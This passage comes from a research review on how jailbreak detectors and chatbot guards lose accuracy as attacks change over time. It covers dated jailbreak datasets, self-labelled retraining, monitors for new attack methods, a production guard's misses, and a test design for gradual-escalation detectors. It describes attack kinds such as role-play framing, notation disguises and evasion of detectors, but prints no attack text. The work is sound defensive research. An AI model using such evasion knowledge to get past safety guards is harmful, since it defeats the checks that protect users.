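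When a developer trains a target model to refuse a well-known attack, attackers have a reason to drop it and share ones that still work. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used automatic toxicity scores to follow WildChat conversations over time. The toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, but that of the replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. The paper attributes the fall to updates to the target models. The attacks may still have changed, because a toxicity score may not register a new disguise for an old request.

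Updates to the target can also make a detector that reads the target's internal activations less accurate. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that small model updates can silently break toxicity classifiers built on embeddings, the vectors a model computes for a text. The paper recommends retraining such classifiers after every update.

### Nine months of dated jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, 2025) tested a detector on later attacks without updating it. Each attack was a single message that combined a reusable piece of text (the exploit) with a harmful request (the payload). Their data set has 3,900 such jailbreaks and 19,650 innocent prompts from February to December 2023.

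About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated, using exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on exploits. The team used 188 archived snapshots of the site to estimate how popular 76 exploits were on each day, then drew ten for each day. On average, half of the draws favoured exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. About 900 more jailbreaks came from dated posts on sites such as Reddit and Discord, and the innocent prompts came from WildChat. The team paired most exploits with random payloads, so the data mainly reflect changes in how people attacked, not in what they wanted.

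The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month and tested it on the next nine. At a 0.1% false positive rate, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The table compares it with versions retrained every week.

| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives | Missed in the last month, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
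| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | – |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The size of the decline is uncertain. The frozen detector's nine-month averages had a margin of error of two percentage points over ten repetitions, and the last-month figure comes from a single run. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks contain at most 76 different exploits, so a few popular ones could account for many of the misses. The retrained detectors had more and newer training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

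### Why the detector's own labels were enough

In self-labelling, the current detector labels each week's new prompts, and the team retrains it on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. After the first month, this needs no human labels.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works when attacks change slowly. Suppose a detector recognises attacks up to two steps away from those in its training data, and attacks move one step a month. Without retraining, the detector starts to miss attacks after two months. With weekly retraining, new attacks are only a quarter of a step from last week's, so the detector still labels them correctly. *MORPH* (2024) gives a similar explanation for malware detectors. But if attacks jump three steps at once, the detector labels the new ones innocent and then trains on those mistakes. *ADAPT* (2025), also about malware, calls this self-poisoning.

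Piet and colleagues found several conditions under which self-labelling did poorly. They repeated the test with one week of human-labelled data at the start instead of a month, and measured misses at a 0.3% false positive rate:

| Retraining | Missed with human labels | Missed with own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Monthly | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Every two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

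At a 1% false positive rate, self-labelling from one week of data was worse than never retraining. Self-labelling did help TinyLlama, a smaller model that started with a full month of data. TinyLlama missed 6.5% of attacks without retraining, 5.4% when retrained on its own labels and 0.3% when retrained on human labels.

The data set probably made self-labelling easier than it would be in production. The same exploits returned repeatedly with different payloads, so a detector that recognised one in its first week could more easily recognise later copies. Attacks were also common, making up about a sixth of the prompts. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, more than 90% of the new examples the detector labelled as attacks would be harmless, even at a 0.1% false positive rate.

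Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. Attackers who tested their messages against the detector could change them much faster than the 2023 exploits changed.

### Monitors for new kinds of attack

To catch sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that tests what an exploit does rather than how it is worded. When the target model's reply looks harmful, a language model separates the exploit from the payload. The monitor then combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests and sends them to a small test model. If the replies cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor classifies the original message as a jailbreak.

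At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of the familiar jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, more than the retrained detector missed. But on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the training data, the monitor caught 79% and 51% of the prompts that produced harmful replies, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%. The researchers suggest using the monitor to find new attacks for human analysts, who could add them to the training data.

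This monitor would probably not work on gradual escalation without major changes. It needs text it can reuse with another harmful request, but a gradual attack usually builds to one particular aim over the whole conversation.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, instead ask whether any known attack method could explain a series of recent attack prompts. For each prompt $X_r$ and known method $k$, they calculate $p_k(X_r)$, roughly the share of stored examples of that method that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. They then average the evidence against each method over ten prompts and keep the smallest average:

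$$C_t = \min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\ln p_k(X_r)$$

A high $C_t$ means that no known method explains the prompts well. The monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row. It detected 46% of the new methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole series detected 65%. Both need several prompts from the same new method, so they can't protect against the method's first use.

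### A production guard in 2026

More recent evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese company that sells a guard for chatbots. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested the version that Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026 against six threats that emerged in customer traffic or elsewhere over the following three months. Some of the researchers work at Sangfor. They report recall and false positive rates for two of the threats:

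| New threat | Recall, March version | False positive rate, March version | Recall after update | False positive rate after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 17.8% | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 97.4% | 66.9% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The guard missed most of the gambling requests. It caught nearly all the role-play attacks, but it also wrongly flagged two thirds of the innocent role-play, and a test that measured only recall would not have detected those false positives.

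The researchers chose the six threats from 15 that required updates, so these figures don't show how much the guard declined overall. In these tests, training on earlier threats gave limited protection against the next one. After updates for the first five, the guard's F1 on the sixth, requests disguised in mathematical notation, had risen only from 0.58 to 0.69. An update for that threat raised it to 0.97.

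Sangfor's system generates training examples and retrains the guard in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. People confirm each new threat before retraining starts, which makes it harder for an attacker to poison the training data. Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when inputs look unusual. Two of the new harmful subjects never triggered an update because the messages looked ordinary. Gradual attacks also consist largely of ordinary-looking messages, so they could fail to trigger updates too.

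### What is missing for gradual escalation

Piet and colleagues excluded multi-turn attacks, and Ming and colleagues left them to future work. No published study appears to have frozen an escalation detector and retested it on attacks from later months. There also seems to be no public collection of dated gradual attacks for such a test.

The available multi-turn studies compare detectors across different kinds of attack, but not across attacks from different dates. Sheta and Masoudi found that GradSafe worked moderately well on MHJ but worse than guessing on Crescendo. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes two detectors for models that read both images and text. Both failed on SafeMTData's escalating attacks when trained without any, but improved dramatically when 5 to 10 examples were added. The training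 and test examples came from the same collection, so the detectors may have learned its style.

Escalation detectors could decline more slowly than detectors of fixed exploits. A gradual attack doesn't depend on a well-known prompt that attackers later stop using, and a detector that judges the attacker's aim might still work when the wording changes. But a program can write a new conversation for every attempt and adapt it to the target's replies, so the attacks could also change faster. The 2023 results show that decline over months is possible, but they don't measure how fast escalation detectors decline.

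### When an update weakens other defences

Malware researchers have a longer record of testing classifiers on later data. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied seven types of Android malware detector over three years. Without updates, the detectors' average F1 was 0.80 in the first month, but only 0.27 on a summary measure covering all three years.

The study compared two remedies. Monthly updates add newly labelled apps to the training data, while hardening trains the detector on malware changed to evade it. The evasion figures below are for an attacker with full access to the original detector.

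| Detector | F1 over three years | Evasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.27 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.50 | 98.2% |
| Hardening | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| Hardening, then ordinary monthly updates | 0.48 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates that include evasive examples | 0.49 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates helped the hardened detectors keep up with new malware but made them much easier to evade. Including evasive examples in each update avoided nearly all of this loss. But the attackers used a fixed strategy from the original training period, so the last row doesn't show how well the detectors would resist attackers who also adapt. In another experiment, doubling the range of changes an attacker could make raised the attacker's success rate against hardened detectors from 8.7% to 91.3%.

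The same conflict could affect guards. In Karne's experiment, training improved results on outside test sets, but adding safe prompts on sensitive subjects removed that gain. An operator who trains a guard on gradual attacks and later updates it only on recent traffic could lose some of the earlier improvement. Keeping the older attacks in every update and retesting on them would reduce that risk.

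### A dated test for escalation detectors

To measure the decline directly, a tester would freeze the detector, including its instructions, context window and rule for combining turns. The tester would then collect gradual attacks and innocent conversations from each month, matched for length and subject. People should label them, because the detector would label the attacks it missed as innocent.

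Testing every combination of old and new conversations would separate changes in attacks from changes in innocent use. In this invented example, the tester sets the threshold each time to flag 1% of the innocent conversations:

| Recall | Innocent conversations from month 1 | Innocent conversations from month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from month 1 | 80% | 72% |
| Attacks from month 12 | 65% | 55% |

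Changes in the attacks alone lower recall by 15 points. Changes in innocent use alone lower it by 8 points, perhaps because more users now ask detailed technical questions, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives at 1%. The tester should also report recall and the false positive rate at the original threshold, since an operator who never adjusts the threshold would get those results.

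Changes in the target model need a separate comparison, because a newer model writes different replies and may refuse at different points. The tester could run the same attack program with the same goals against the old and new targets. Hu and colleagues sort the jailbreaks in their benchmark into seven strategies, and a similar breakdown of each month's results would show whether recall fell within each strategy or attackers moved to one that is harder to detect.

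To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, a tester would need about 290 independent attacks from each period. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,090 from each. Conversations from one template would count for much less because they aren't independent.

*WildChat* (2024) describes a dataset of 1 million dated chats, with over 2.5 million turns, that could supply innocent conversations for testing. Most are short, though, and few would match a long escalation. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of users in a later, larger version of the dataset have only one conversation, so a tester can rarely tell whether people changed their habits or different people arrived. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that version's collection period, which could be mistaken for a change in ordinary use.

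Automatic monitoring can't replace the labelled test. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. It detected 87% of artificial shifts, but most of these replaced innocent prompts with harmful ones, and a change in a few rare attacks would move the overall scores far less. Mixed production traffic raised the monitor's false alarm rate by a factor of 5.4 unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. An alarm can still prompt an operator to label a new sample of conversations and check whether the detector has become less accurate.
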